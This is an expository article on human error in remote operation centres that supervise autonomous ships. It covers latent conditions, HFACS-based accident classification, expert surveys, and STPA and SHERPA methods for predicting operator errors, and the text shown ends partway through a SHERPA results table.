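# Human error in the remote supervision of autonomous ships: latent causes, workload, vigilance, fatigue and trust

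## Shore-based operators and the idea of latent error

Some ships now sail with few or no people aboard, while operators in control rooms on land watch them and sometimes steer them. Researchers who study human error in this work examine why operators make mistakes, and how much of the cause lies with the designers, managers and regulators who set the conditions of the work long before.

*Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness, July 2026) describes how a crew ashore might supervise several cargo ships that navigate themselves. The arrangement is a design from the research project SEAMLESS, and the account comes from people who are building it. The crew sees only the most critical information about each ship, which allows a few people to follow many ships. When one ship runs into difficulty, the crew gets an alert, the screens change to a full picture of that ship,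 and a navigator starts to work out what is wrong. If a second ship has trouble in the meantime, another crew ashore takes responsibility for it. The main difficulty is already present in this design, because a long quiet stretch and a few hurried minutes make very different demands on the same person.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". A MASS may therefore have a crew aboard. A ship counts as a MASS only if its technology augments or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do. A remote operation centre (ROC) is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. Many papers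 use the term "shore control centre" instead. A remote operator is a qualified person who works there, monitoring one or more ships and intervening when needed.

### Degrees of autonomy, and what was sailing in 2026

In 2018 IMO sorted these ships into four degrees of autonomy. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, summarise them:

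1. a ship with automated processes and decision support;
2. a remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard;
3. a remotely controlled ship without seafarers aboard;
4. a fully autonomous ship.

Calling a ship of the fourth degree "fully" autonomous is a little misleading, because people would still monitor and support it, usually from shore. A ship can also change degree during a voyage. The definitions in the 2026 Code don't use degrees. They treat each function of the ship as autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board, and the mix can change between phases of a voyage.

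A ship with nobody aboard also differs from one whose bridge is empty some of the time. In June 2026 the classification society ABS, which assesses ships against technical safety standards, agreed with a shipowner, a shipbuilder and an autonomy company to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" for a very large ore carrier. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), the bridge would be empty only in defined low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passage. The officers would be elsewhere on the ship, and when the automation reached its limits, one of them could go up to the bridge and look out of the window. The main uncertainty is how long that would take. With nobody aboard, any job that the operator cannot do over the data link has to wait until somebody reaches the ship.

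Ships of that second kind were still rare in 2026. In May, IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) described their number as limited, with successful trials growing. Most of the named examples are small working craft. Fenstad (2026) reported in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* that two uncrewed vessels of the Norwegian company Reach were by then sailing in the North Sea and in Australian waters. The company's Reach Remote 1 is 24 metres long and maps and inspects the seabed. In the survey company Ocean Infinity's coastal surveillance work in the Middle East, one control centre ashore can oversee several vessels at once. Haagensen (2026), an executive of the company, wrote in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* that control there is redistributed rather than removed.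 In September, OMS Group opened an ROC in Singapore for its long-range survey vessels. It employs certified master mariners as the vessels' pilots, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026).

Freight is further behind. According to Krogness, the electric vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still had two people aboard in July while it awaited final approval. The arrangement in the opening watch, where one crew supervised many ships, was also only starting to appear. Gilissen (2026), in *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, saw the industry beginning to move from one operator per vessel to one operator supervising several. Most of these accounts come from the companies or the trade press, so they are good evidence that the operations exist but weak evidence of how well the people in them perform.

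### What the operator does

ISO/TS 23860, an international vocabulary standard for autonomous ships, lists four modes of work for an ROC. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, explain them with examples. In *monitoring*, the operator follows the ship, its automation and its surroundings through displays and alarms, and looks for deviations. *Strategic control* means giving instructions to a whole fleet, such as a policy for saving fuel in certain conditions. *Tactical control* concerns one ship and the near future. The operator changes the route or speed, and the automation still steers. In *direct control*, the operator overrides the automation and works the ship's functions personally, as may be necessary in a lock or at a berth.

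The first three are forms of supervisory control, in which automation does the task and a person watches, sets goals and steps in. Direct control is closer to ordinary ship handling, but done through a data link.

A single port call can involve several modes of supervision. Neurohr and colleagues describe a MASS approaching a harbour under its own automation, where the harbour's shape makes berthing difficult. The operator ashore starts by monitoring. If the approach looks too fast, the operator can intervene tactically by reducing speed. If that is not enough, the operator takes direct control of individual functions for the last stretch to the quay. The changes between modes deserve the most attention, because Zhang and colleagues, in a review of 100 studies, found that operators' unsafe actions were concentrated in transfers of control and in emergencies.

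### Handover and takeover

Control can pass to the operator through a handover, in which the automation detects a problem and gives the operator control, or a takeover, in which the operator detects the problem and takes control unasked. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Neurohr and colleagues, for example, head their port case "takeover request", although it is a handover as defined here. IMO's term "override" covers both.

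The two routes break down in different ways. A handover depends on the automation noticing the problem and on the alarm reaching a person who can still do something about it. A takeover depends on the person noticing something that the automation has missed, perhaps after hours in which nothing happened. Zhang and colleagues list five ways in which an event can unfold:

| Who notices the problem | What happens next | Outcome |
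|---|---|---|
| Automation | It proposes a solution and the operator accepts | Automation carries out the plan |
| Automation | It proposes a solution and the operator rejects it | Operator steers (handover) |
| Automation | It finds no solution | Operator steers (handover) |
| Operator only | Operator steps in | Operator steers (takeover) |
| Nobody | Nothing | The hazard remains |

In the first row, an operator who accepts a bad plan has made an error without touching the controls. The last row is the main problem for counting errors, because when nobody notices a hazard, the log shows no alarm or intervention.

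Both routes take time. *Foundation models on the bridge*, a 2025 paper on hazard detection for autonomous vessels, cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Under the IMO Code, the operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" before assuming responsibility, but the provision does not specify a time in seconds.

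The operator needs the time to build situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. IMO's definition covers the condition of the ship's own systems as well as its surroundings. Suppose that, during the port call above, a ferry leaves its berth. The operator sees the ferry's radar echo begin to move (perception), realises that its course crosses the channel (comprehension), and expects the two ships to meet at the harbour mouth (projection). Missing the echo rules out the later steps, but an operator who sees it can still misjudge where the ferry is going. Every step depends on data from the sensors and the link, because an operator ashore can neither feel the ship move nor see its surroundings directly.

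### Active failures and latent conditions

The British psychologist James Reason argued in *Human Error* (1990) that the search for the cause of an operator's mistake should usually extend beyond the operator. He distinguished active failures from latent errors, which he later preferred to call latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by the person at the controls that has an almost immediate effect. A latent condition is a weakness in design, staffing, training, management or rules that goes unnoticed, sometimes for years, until it combines with other events. The people who create latent conditions are typically far from the accident in time and place, and their decisions often looked reasonable when they made them.

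The loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* is the standard shipping example of latent error. On 6 March 1987 the ferry left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the officer who should have made sure they were closed had left the loading deck without doing so. Those were active failures, but there were also latent ones. The master could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator light to show whether they were shut. Other masters in the company had asked for such lights, but managers had refused. Company orders also in effect required the loading officer to be in two places at once shortly before departure. If the crewman had woken up that evening, the ferry would probably have sailed safely, but these latent failures would have remained.

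### Why the error moves when the crew leaves

The high share of accidents caused by people is often used to argue for autonomous ships, but it does not show that a ship without a crew would avoid most of those accidents. Zhang and colleagues repeat an estimate that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of collisions, a figure that does not identify whose error it was or what had set that person up to make it. Taking the crew off a ship removes one group of people who can commit active failures but creates another in the ROC. Everyone who can create latent conditions remains and, if anything, has more scope to do so, because engineers now have to decide in advance many things that an officer on the bridge used to decide on the spot.

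Removing the crew eliminates some errors, such as a lone officer falling asleep on the bridge, and an accident to an empty ship endangers fewer people. The total number of accidents may fall, but the operating record is too short, and too dominated by small survey vessels, to show whether it will.

Lisanne Bainbridge made a related argument about industrial automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to automate as much of the job as possible, but they make errors of their own. The operator still has to do whatever they could not work out how to automate, which tends to be the hard part, and has less practice for it. Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, point to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The automatic flight system detected faulty airspeed readings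 and handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled. French investigators named the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude as one of the contributing causes. In Reason's terms, the pilots' inputs were the active failure and the gap in their training was a latent condition. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, predicts a similar loss of skill in remote operators who seldom need to intervene, but this is a concept paper and does not measure the effect.

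Suppose that during the port call the picture on the operator's screen lags several seconds behind the ship, and the display doesn't indicate the lag. The operator orders a turn too late and the ship strikes the quay. The late turn is the active failure, and it is what the log will show. Neurohr and colleagues list inadequate warning that information is out of date among the possible design faults of an ROC, along with cluttered displays, information overload and communication channels without a backup. The operator could not have fixed the display that day, nor the staffing, which might also have contributed if a manager had added a second ship to a centre set up for one.

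Designers' beliefs about operators can also be a latent condition. Veitch and colleagues interviewed nine designers and researchers, and five navigators from two partly automated Norwegian ferries. The designers saw the navigator as part of a larger control system but gave little weight to on-the-spot skill and judgement, except in the most controlled takeovers. The navigators described themselves more as backups who step in ad hoc. The sample was small and the navigators worked aboard their ships, so the study cannot establish how remote operators see their own work. It does suggest that designers may be planning for an operator unlike the one who will do the job. Kei (2026), a vice president of ABS, similarly complained in *MASS Momentum* that too little attention is given to how people will supervise autonomous systems and intervene in them, and that training has not kept pace with the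 technology.

An accident investigator who stops at the late turn will probably recommend more training for the operator and leave the next operator with the same display. Investigators therefore need to work back from the unsafe act to the conditions behind it, and schemes such as the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) are designed to help them do so.

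## Classifying the causes of error with HFACS

Reason argued that investigators should look behind the unsafe act, but he did not specify what they should look for. His theory is often called the Swiss cheese model because it represents an organisation's defences as slices with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, objected that the theory never defined the holes. They drew up a list of holes from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined it with data from the army, the air force and two civilian agencies. The resulting system, HFACS, has four levels.

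### The four levels

Analysts start at the accident and work backwards, so the first level is the unsafe act, which may be an error or a violation. *Skill-based errors* occur in routine actions that need little thought, as when a pilot skips an item on a checklist. In a *decision error*, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. A *perceptual error* is a wrong response to a misleading impression, and the illusion alone doesn't count.

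Violations are deliberate. A *routine violation* is a habit that supervisors tolerate, like driving slightly over the speed limit. An *exceptional violation* is not typical of either the person or the workplace. When analysts find a routine violation, they have to look further up the organisation, because somebody there was not enforcing the rule.

The second level, preconditions, covers the state of the people involved and how well they worked together. It includes tiredness, illness, distraction, tasks beyond a person's ability and poor communication. In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades while its crew were busy with a burnt-out indicator light and nobody was watching the altitude. Shappell and Wiegmann use the crash as an example of poor crew coordination, but they also describe fixation on a warning light as a typical skill-based error. One accident is therefore usually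 classified under several causes, often at different levels.

The third level is unsafe supervision. Supervisors may plan work that exposes people to needless risk, leave a known problem uncorrected, break the rules themselves, or fail to train or guide people. The top level, organisational influences, covers how managers allocate money and staff, the working atmosphere, and the procedures and schedules that govern daily work. A budget cut that reduces flying practice, for example, can leave a supervisor with only unpractised pilots to send on a difficult flight. The 2000 version had 17 categories across the four levels, and later versions have 19.

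### The maritime version

Chen (2010), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of Marine Accidents Using a Human Factor Framework*, adapted HFACS to ships and called the result HFACS-MA, for maritime accidents. Chen kept the two upper levels and rebuilt the two lower ones to fit IMO's guidelines for accident investigators. HFACS-MA follows Reason in dividing errors into skill-based slips and lapses; *rule-based mistakes*, in which a person applies a familiar rule to the wrong situation; and *knowledge-based mistakes*, in which no familiar rule fits and the person has to reason the problem out.

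The preconditions follow the SHEL model, which puts the operator at the centre of four elements: software, hardware, environment and "liveware", meaning other people. Errors arise where the operator and one of these elements are poorly matched. "Software" here includes procedures, manuals and charts as well as computer programs.

Chen's thesis still had four levels. The version that Chen, Wall and colleagues (2013) published in *A Human and Organisational Factors (HOFs) analysis method for marine casualties* has a fifth, for causes outside the company, and 21 categories in all:

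| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| External factors | Legislation gaps; administration oversights; design flaws |
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operation; failure to correct known problem; supervisory violations |
| Preconditions | Condition of operator(s); software; hardware; physical environment; technological environment; liveware |
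| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors; rule-based mistakes; knowledge-based mistakes; routine violations; exceptional violations |

A legislation gap is a missing or defective rule, while an administration oversight is an authority's failure to apply an existing rule. The technological environment, despite its name, means harbours, waterways and traffic control.

### Coding an invented event

In this invented example, an operator in an ROC is watching three cargo ships at 04:10. The automation on one of them cannot identify a small radar echo ahead and raises an alarm. The operator silences the alarm without opening the full picture of that ship, and goes back to another ship that is entering a busy traffic lane. Eleven minutes later, the ship that raised the alarm hits a fishing boat.

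The analyst first lists the causes, using the alarm log, the rosters, company emails and interviews, and then assigns each one to a category:

| Finding | Level | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The operator silences the alarm without checking the echo | Unsafe acts | Skill-based error |
| The operator is in the tenth hour of a night shift and slept badly the day before | Preconditions | Condition of operator(s) |
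| The alarm sounds the same as notices about minor matters | Preconditions | Software |
| A colleague went on a break without mentioning the fishing boats in the area | Preconditions | Liveware |
| The supervisor has had written complaints about false alarms for months and has done nothing | Unsafe supervision | Failure to correct known problem |
| The supervisor's break plan leaves one operator with all three ships | Unsafe supervision | Planned inappropriate operation |
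| Managers cut the night shift from three operators to two | Organisational influences | Resource management |
| The rules set no limit on the number of ships per operator | External factors | Legislation gap |

The table gives a possible history of the collision when read from the bottom up. Because the rules set no limit, the managers could lawfully cut the shift to two operators. Every break then left one person in charge of all the ships, and on this night that person was tired and had heard many false alarms. The analyst needs evidence for each link. If the centre used to leave one operator alone even when three were on shift, the staffing cut probably made no difference and should be removed from the list of causes.

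The table does not show which cause mattered most or which remedy would do the most good, so Chen used other tools to assess these and tried them on the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Chen compared replacing only the crew with posting two people at the bow door, fitting a door monitor, and introducing tougher rules or a barrier against water surging across the deck. Over five years, replacing the crew had an expected value of about £4.6 million, compared with £13.6 million to £15.1 million for the other options. This ranking mostly follows from Chen's assumptions that a new crew would leave the danger almost unchanged and that the other measures would cut it by 80% or 95%.

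### What 32 experts thought mattered

Remotely controlled merchant ships have no accident record that could provide better numbers, so Wróbel, Gil and Chae (2021) surveyed experts for *On the Influence of Human Factors on Safety of Remotely-Controlled Merchant Vessels*. In September 2020 they sent an online questionnaire to people with industrial or academic experience of autonomous shipping, and 32 completed it. Nineteen respondents were from South Korea, six from Poland, two from Germany and one from each of five other countries. All but four were men.

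Each respondent set 75 sliders. Each slider represented the influence of one HFACS-MA category on a category in the level below, such as the influence of resource management on inadequate supervision. The sliders showed no numbers and ran from full reduction, through neutral in the middle, to full amplification. The researchers converted each position into a strength between 0 and 100 and ignored its direction, so a strong reduction counted the same as an equally strong amplification. They discarded 16 of the 2,400 answers as outliers.

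In Wróbel and colleagues' tables, two categories had influence scores well above the median. "Condition of operator(s)" had a median influence of 57 on knowledge-based mistakes, 53 on skill-based errors and 51.5 on rule-based mistakes, compared with a median of 36 for all links between preconditions and unsafe acts. "Failure to correct known problem" scored 51.5 for its influence on hardware and 49 for its influence on the operator's condition, compared with a median of 34 for links at that stage.

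"Planned inappropriate operation", the category for the break plan in the invented event, scored low, never above 29. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that the experts expected people to make up for bad planning during the voyage. That would be hard for a tired operator supervising three ships alone. Hardware scored between 22 and 32.5 for its influence on unsafe acts, which seems low given that the operator relies on equipment for all information about the ship.

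The experts also disagreed widely. The ratings with the highest median, 57, had a mean of only 49 and a standard deviation of 31. The operator's influence on skill-based errors had the highest mean, 54. With 32 respondents and a spread that wide, each mean has a standard error of five or six points, so the order of the top few ratings is not reliable.

### Why a rating is not a frequency

A median of 57 is the middle of the slider positions a group of people chose when rating how strongly the operator's condition influences knowledge-based mistakes. It does not mean that the condition causes 57% of those mistakes or makes them 57% more likely. Even if the group judged the influence correctly, the number of accidents would also depend on how often the cause is present.

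Suppose operators make one serious error in every 100 shifts. Severe fatigue doubles that rate but affects only 5% of shifts, while a poor display raises it by a fifth on every shift. Over 1,000 shifts, fatigue adds half an error and the display adds two, so the display causes four times as many extra errors even though its influence is weaker. The survey measured something like the strength of each influence, but not how often each cause occurs.

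Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their results as opinions, "not necessarily facts". They argue that somebody has to assess these ships before they enter service, when experts are among the best sources available. That is a fair reason for doing the survey. The results can help a designer decide what to examine first, but they can't support a claim about which errors cause most accidents.

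Wróbel and colleagues also concluded that the experts gave active failures more weight than latent ones, and they took this to reflect a general belief that the operator is the last and most important barrier. Their figures support this only weakly. The links from the organisation to its supervisors had the highest median of any stage, 40, and the experts had no slider for rating how much an unsafe act contributes to an accident. The experts did rate the influence of the operator's condition highly, but that condition is a precondition, which Shappell and Wiegmann class as a latent failure. Influences so close to the unsafe act may also be easier to judge, as Wróbel and colleagues themselves suspected.

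If experts do believe that safety depends mainly on the operator, that belief could become a latent condition in the ROCs they help plan.

### A second survey, with new categories

Li and Yuen (2024), in *A human factor analysis of remote-control failure for maritime autonomous surface ships*, built a framework for remote operation. They collected 31 human factors from the literature and expert interviews and arranged them in ten categories based on HFACS. They then sent questionnaires to experts chosen for their knowledge of ship operations and automation.

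The experts gave their answers as degrees of belief. In this kind of survey, a respondent can put, say, 60% of their belief on "high" risk and 30% on "medium", and leave the rest unassigned. Li and Yuen combined the answers using evidential reasoning, a procedure for merging uncertain judgements, and a Bayesian network built from if-then rules. One such rule might be that a likely factor with severe consequences is probably a high risk. Adverse mental states and adverse cognitive states ranked as the two most threatening categories.

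This broadly agrees with the high rating for "condition of operator(s)" in the earlier survey. But both groups of experts were judging a kind of work that hardly existed yet, using categories derived from the same scheme, so their agreement is better evidence of what specialists believe than of what goes wrong in an ROC.

### Do analysts agree on the codes?

The first row of the invented event could fit at least three categories. If the operator meant to check the echo but was distracted, silencing the alarm was a skill-based error. If the operator silenced the alarm because it was nearly always false, that was a rule-based mistake. If the centre's procedure required a check but everyone on the night shift skipped it, the omission was a routine violation. The alarm log would be identical in all three cases, but the remedies would differ.

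Researchers dispute how often analysts disagree in practice. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Two of the three reviewers had created HFACS. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that only six of the papers had specifically examined reliability, and that five of those six found the coding unreliable.

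Part of the disagreement concerns the US Department of Defense's version, which adds a layer of about 147 finer codes. O'Connor first evaluated it in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*. Burnham pointed out that overall agreement in such studies looked good mainly because coders agreed about codes that plainly did not apply. For example, if two coders each pick five of 147 codes and have none in common, they still agree on the 137 that neither picked, or 93% of the codes. According to Burnham, the Air Force stopped coding two classes of ground mishap in October 2015 because the results were unreliable.

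In a reply printed with Burnham's letter, Shappell argued that the finer codes were local additions and therefore not a test of HFACS itself. He also blamed poor training and studies in which coders had to find the causes before classifying them. His best evidence was *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), in which 125 safety professionals classified 95 causes from real industrial accidents after a two-day workshop, and again two weeks later. The coders' agreement with one another was acceptable, and their agreement with their own earlier answers was slightly higher.

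The reply holds for sorting causes into categories but not for finding them. Ergai and colleagues gave their coders ready-made causes, five for each of the 19 categories, whereas someone investigating an ROC has to find the causes first. Agreement was also far from perfect when three trained analysts coded observations from heart operations. Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, in *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, reported a kappa of about 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A single analyst's coding of an ROC event is therefore best treated as provisional until a second person has independently coded the same evidence.

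### Hindsight

Suppose an operator silences an alarm and the ship then hits a fishing boat. An analyst who knows about the collision will see silencing the alarm as the decisive moment, but to the operator it was one alarm among many. If the operator had silenced forty like it that month without harm, doing so again may have looked reasonable.

The category "failure to correct known problem" is especially prone to this bias. Shappell and Wiegmann illustrate it with colleagues who tell investigators after a fatal crash that they "knew it would happen to him some day". People say this much more readily after a crash than before one. An analyst can guard against the bias by counting a problem as known only if it has a dated record, like the written complaints in the invented event.

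Selecting only accidents creates a related difficulty. In *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, Kaci and Sharma (2026) coded 569 decision points from 30 British reports on ships that ran aground, using categories based on the Swiss cheese model. The two recurring patterns were a single watchkeeper who relied on automation and left decisions unmade, and an overloaded team that communicated badly and acted late. Both would be worrying in an ROC. But the study has no comparison group of safe voyages, so it can't show whether lone watchkeeping is more common before a grounding than at other times. Kaci and Sharma also don't report how well independent coders agreed.

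### One-way causes and old categories

In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, every slider linked one level to the level directly below. The survey therefore could not capture the direct effect of a rule on working hours on an operator's fatigue, or influences that run upwards. For instance, operators who silence false alarms quickly may give a supervisor the impression that the system is running smoothly. The supervisor then adds another ship, the alarms multiply, and the operators silence them even faster. An analyst can record each of these facts in HFACS, but the list of categories won't show that they form a loop.

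*State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the field, accepts that older methods have been useful but argues for shifting the focus from individual error to the failure of whole systems. Defenders of HFACS can answer that two of its original four levels, supervision and organisational influences, already look beyond the person at the controls, and that Shappell and Wiegmann expected the organisation to affect every level below it. Analysts who use HFACS can also map feedback loops separately. *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* combines it with STPA, a method designed to examine feedback.

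A more practical problem is that the framework dates from 2013, and Wróbel and colleagues warn that it may not fit autonomous ships. Some cases are hard to classify. If the automation chooses a bad course, the analyst has to classify the error as software or a design flaw, because only people commit unsafe acts. The physical environment could mean the sea around the ship or the room around the operator. A delay in the data link might count as hardware, software or a design flaw.

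New categories such as Li and Yuen's could remove some of these difficulties, but Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell found that coders agreed better when users kept close to the original framework. Results also become harder to compare when each research group invents its own categories for remote operation. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the established levels and publish worked examples for doubtful cases, such as a late video feed, so that every study classifies them the same way.

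### The 80% figure

Writers on shipping safety often state that human error causes about 80% of accidents. *Application of a SOAM based systemic method to conduct a comprehensive analysis* (de Maya, 2022) shows how they pass the figure from paper to paper. It claims that more than 80% of maritime accidents are "due to human factors", and the works it cites include earlier papers by de Maya. One cited work gives a range of 75% to 96%, but only for casualties that human error caused "at least partially". Another gives around 80%. Shappell and Wiegmann gave a similar figure for aviation, 70% to 80%, and they also wrote "at least in part" and cited their own earlier work. *That Unrelenting 80 %* (Verbeek, 2020) challenged the 80% claim directly.

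The usual defence, that many studies arrive at roughly the same number, would be stronger if the studies were independent and counted the same thing. In the invented event, an analyst who counts only unsafe acts finds one error, the operator's, while an analyst who counts every level finds a human decision behind nearly every row, including the sound of the alarm. If one human contribution at any level is enough, almost every accident counts as human error, because people design, maintain and manage everything on a ship.

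Accident reports also leave out the accidents that people prevented. Suppose that a fleet has 100 accidents, 80 of them caused by crew error, and that over the same period its crews prevent another 300 that faulty equipment would have caused. Removing the crews would eliminate the 80, but the automation and the operators ashore would then have to prevent the 300, and no accident database shows how many of those there are.

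## Predicting errors from tasks and control loops

Uncrewed ships have had too few accidents for investigators to learn much from them. Analysts can also predict errors by describing the operator's job in detail, looking for the points where it could go wrong, and asking what in the design or the organisation would make that likely.

Three methods for predicting human error are System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) and Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA). An STPA analyst starts from the commands and feedback that pass between people and machines, a SHERPA analyst from a list of everything the operator does, and an H-SIA analyst from the course of an event.

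### A ferry and two boats

This example is adapted from *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024). A small ferry with no crew carries passengers across a city canal while an operator ashore watches it on a screen. When a boat approaches, the ferry's automation stops the ferry to let it pass. But the stopped ferry now lies in the path of a second approaching boat. The automation can handle only one boat at a time, so the operator has to notice the problem, take control and move the ferry clear. Whether an alarm sounds depends on how the engineers designed the system.

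The operator has little time for this. At 5 knots, the speed of the boats in Cheng and colleagues' version, the second boat covers 50 metres in about 20 seconds.

### STPA: looking for unsafe commands

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no component breaks. The ferry could stop in the wrong place even if its sensors, thrusters and software all worked as specified.

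The analyst begins with the *losses* to avoid, such as injury to passengers or damage to a boat. A *hazard* is a condition of the whole system that can lead to a loss in bad circumstances. Here the hazard is that the ferry is too close to another boat to keep clear of it. Stopping is not a hazard in itself, because a ferry that stops in an empty canal harms nobody. The analyst then turns each hazard into a safety constraint, which here is that the ferry must keep a minimum distance from every other boat.

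Next the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. The operator sends commands through the interface to the automation, which drives the thrusters. Sensor data return from the automation through the interface to the operator.

The analyst then takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the ferry, they might look like this:

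| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The operator leaves the automation in control while the second boat approaches |
| A command is itself unsafe | The operator takes control and steers into the path of the first boat |
| A command comes too early, too late or out of order | The operator takes control when the second boat is already too close |
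| A command lasts too long or ends too soon | The operator gives control back before the second boat has passed |

The last step is to write *causal scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* divides this step into explaining why somebody would give an unsafe command and explaining why a safe command would not take effect.

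An operator might leave the automation in control because the screen correctly shows "stopped for traffic" and the operator takes this to mean that the automation has dealt with both boats. In that case, the latent condition is a gap in the design, because the engineers wrote a message for a successful stop but none for a stop that solves half the problem. If the operator gives the right command and the ferry still stays where it is, the data link may have delayed the command, or the automation may still be sending its own order to stop. The operator has then made no error, and an analyst who studied only the operator's tasks could easily overlook the problem.

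A control structure shows who can command whom, but not the order in which things happen. Valdez Banda (2025) therefore proposed replacing it with diagrams in SysML, a standard notation for engineering systems, some of which show interactions over time. That would help with the ferry, where the problem is a stop that would have been sensible a few seconds earlier.

### Two STPA studies of remote operation

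Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions*, applied STPA to a remote control centre. They analysed a simplified system with three parts (operator, interface and autonomous controller) rather than a particular ship. They relied on secondary data and describe no expert panel. They listed four losses, 12 hazards and 16 unsafe control actions.

Only five of the 16 actions are the operator's; the other 11 belong to the interface and the automation. In one of the five, the operator fails to send a necessary command because the interface did not supply information in time. In another, the operator cannot override the automation because the interface does not allow it.

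Hasbullah and Theotokatos included a cause in their descriptions of most of the operator's unsafe actions, which narrows the search for causes. Their table has no entry for an operator who has timely information but is too tired to act on it, although their text mentions tiredness and poor training. They worked out loss scenarios for only three of the 16 actions, and the scenarios mainly describe consequences, such as a collision or an engine failure, rather than further causes.

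Some of their countermeasures could also create new problems. For example, they recommend that operators confirm information before critical actions, which guards against wrong commands but takes a few seconds that the ferry operator may not have. The analyst would need to add each countermeasure to the control structure and check for new unsafe actions.

*Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, a 2026 study that combines STPA with HFACS, models a ship with a small crew aboard because the researchers saw such ships as a transitional stage. The operator in the model receives commands from the ROC and works the ship through an interface. One safety constraint is that the ship must always have people aboard, so the results apply only indirectly to uncrewed ships.

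The researchers found 27 unsafe control actions, 13 by the operator and 14 by the ship's systems, and 42 causal factors. Finally, they applied HFACS, treating each of the operator's unsafe control actions as an unsafe act and looking for its causes at the higher levels. In their example, an operator gives a collision-avoidance command too late. The cluttered display overloaded the operator with information, simulator training had been inadequate, and nobody was monitoring the operator's workload. These problems arose because managers had put system throughput ahead of control-room design and fatigue management.

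The illustration shows how a latent condition could affect the operator, but the analysis found few such conditions. It classes eight of the 42 causal factors as human factors. Six of those are preconditions, such as limited situation awareness, one concerns supervision, and one concerns an unfair or unclear division of tasks within the organisation. The discussion lists the operator's poor condition, the division of tasks, and physical failure of or damage to the interface as the most frequent factors in high-risk cases, but gives no counts.

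The choice of experts may partly explain why the upper levels are thin. The five experts who helped to identify the hazards, unsafe actions and causes all worked in academia, with specialities such as STPA, human factors and network theory. One had been a ship's officer, but none was a current remote operator or a control centre manager, who would know most about how such centres staff and supervise their shifts.

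### SHERPA: checking every step

SHERPA starts with a *hierarchical task analysis*. The analyst breaks a goal into sub-goals and then single operations, and writes plans that set their order. To keep the ferry clear of both boats, the operator might check the traffic display, check the cameras, press the takeover button, set a speed and heading, and tell the supervisor.

The analyst sorts each operation into one of five types: action, checking, information retrieval, communication or selection. Each type has its own list of possible errors, with 24 across the five types. An action, for example, can be mistimed, incomplete or in the wrong direction, or the operator can do the right thing to the wrong object. For each plausible error, the analyst notes the consequence and whether a later step could correct the error, rates its likelihood and criticality, and suggests a remedy.

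Part of the result for the ferry might be:

| Operation | Error | Consequence | Chance of recovery | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the traffic display | Check omitted | The operator misses the second boat | The cameras may show it | Highlight the boat |
| Press the takeover button | Operation omitted | The ferry stays in the boat's path | Little, unless someone else steps in | Make the alarm more urgent as the boat nears |
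| Set the speed | Right operation, wrong object | The ferry turns but does not move away | Good, if there is time | Separate and label the controls |
| Tell the supervisor | Information not communicated | Nobody comes to help | The supervisor may notice anyway | Repeat the alarm on the supervisor's screen |

In the doctoral thesis *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) used SHERPA to predict errors in a control room for an uncrewed survey vessel. Because the system was still in development, Lynch built the task analysis from training materials, design documents and observation of software tests. Three specialists who had operated the prototype in trials then corrected the analysis. One was training the future operators, and the other two had helped to design the system.

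The analysis has 421 operations. A survey that goes to plan involves 55 of them (13%), and 71% of those are checks. The operator would perform the other 366 only if something unexpected happened. These figures count kinds of operation, not hours of work, but they fit Bainbridge's argument about the work that automation leaves to people.

Lynch predicted 510 errors:

| Type of error | Number | Most common form |
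|---|---|---|
| Action | 323 | Operation omitted (166) |
| Checking | 89 | Check omitted (76) |
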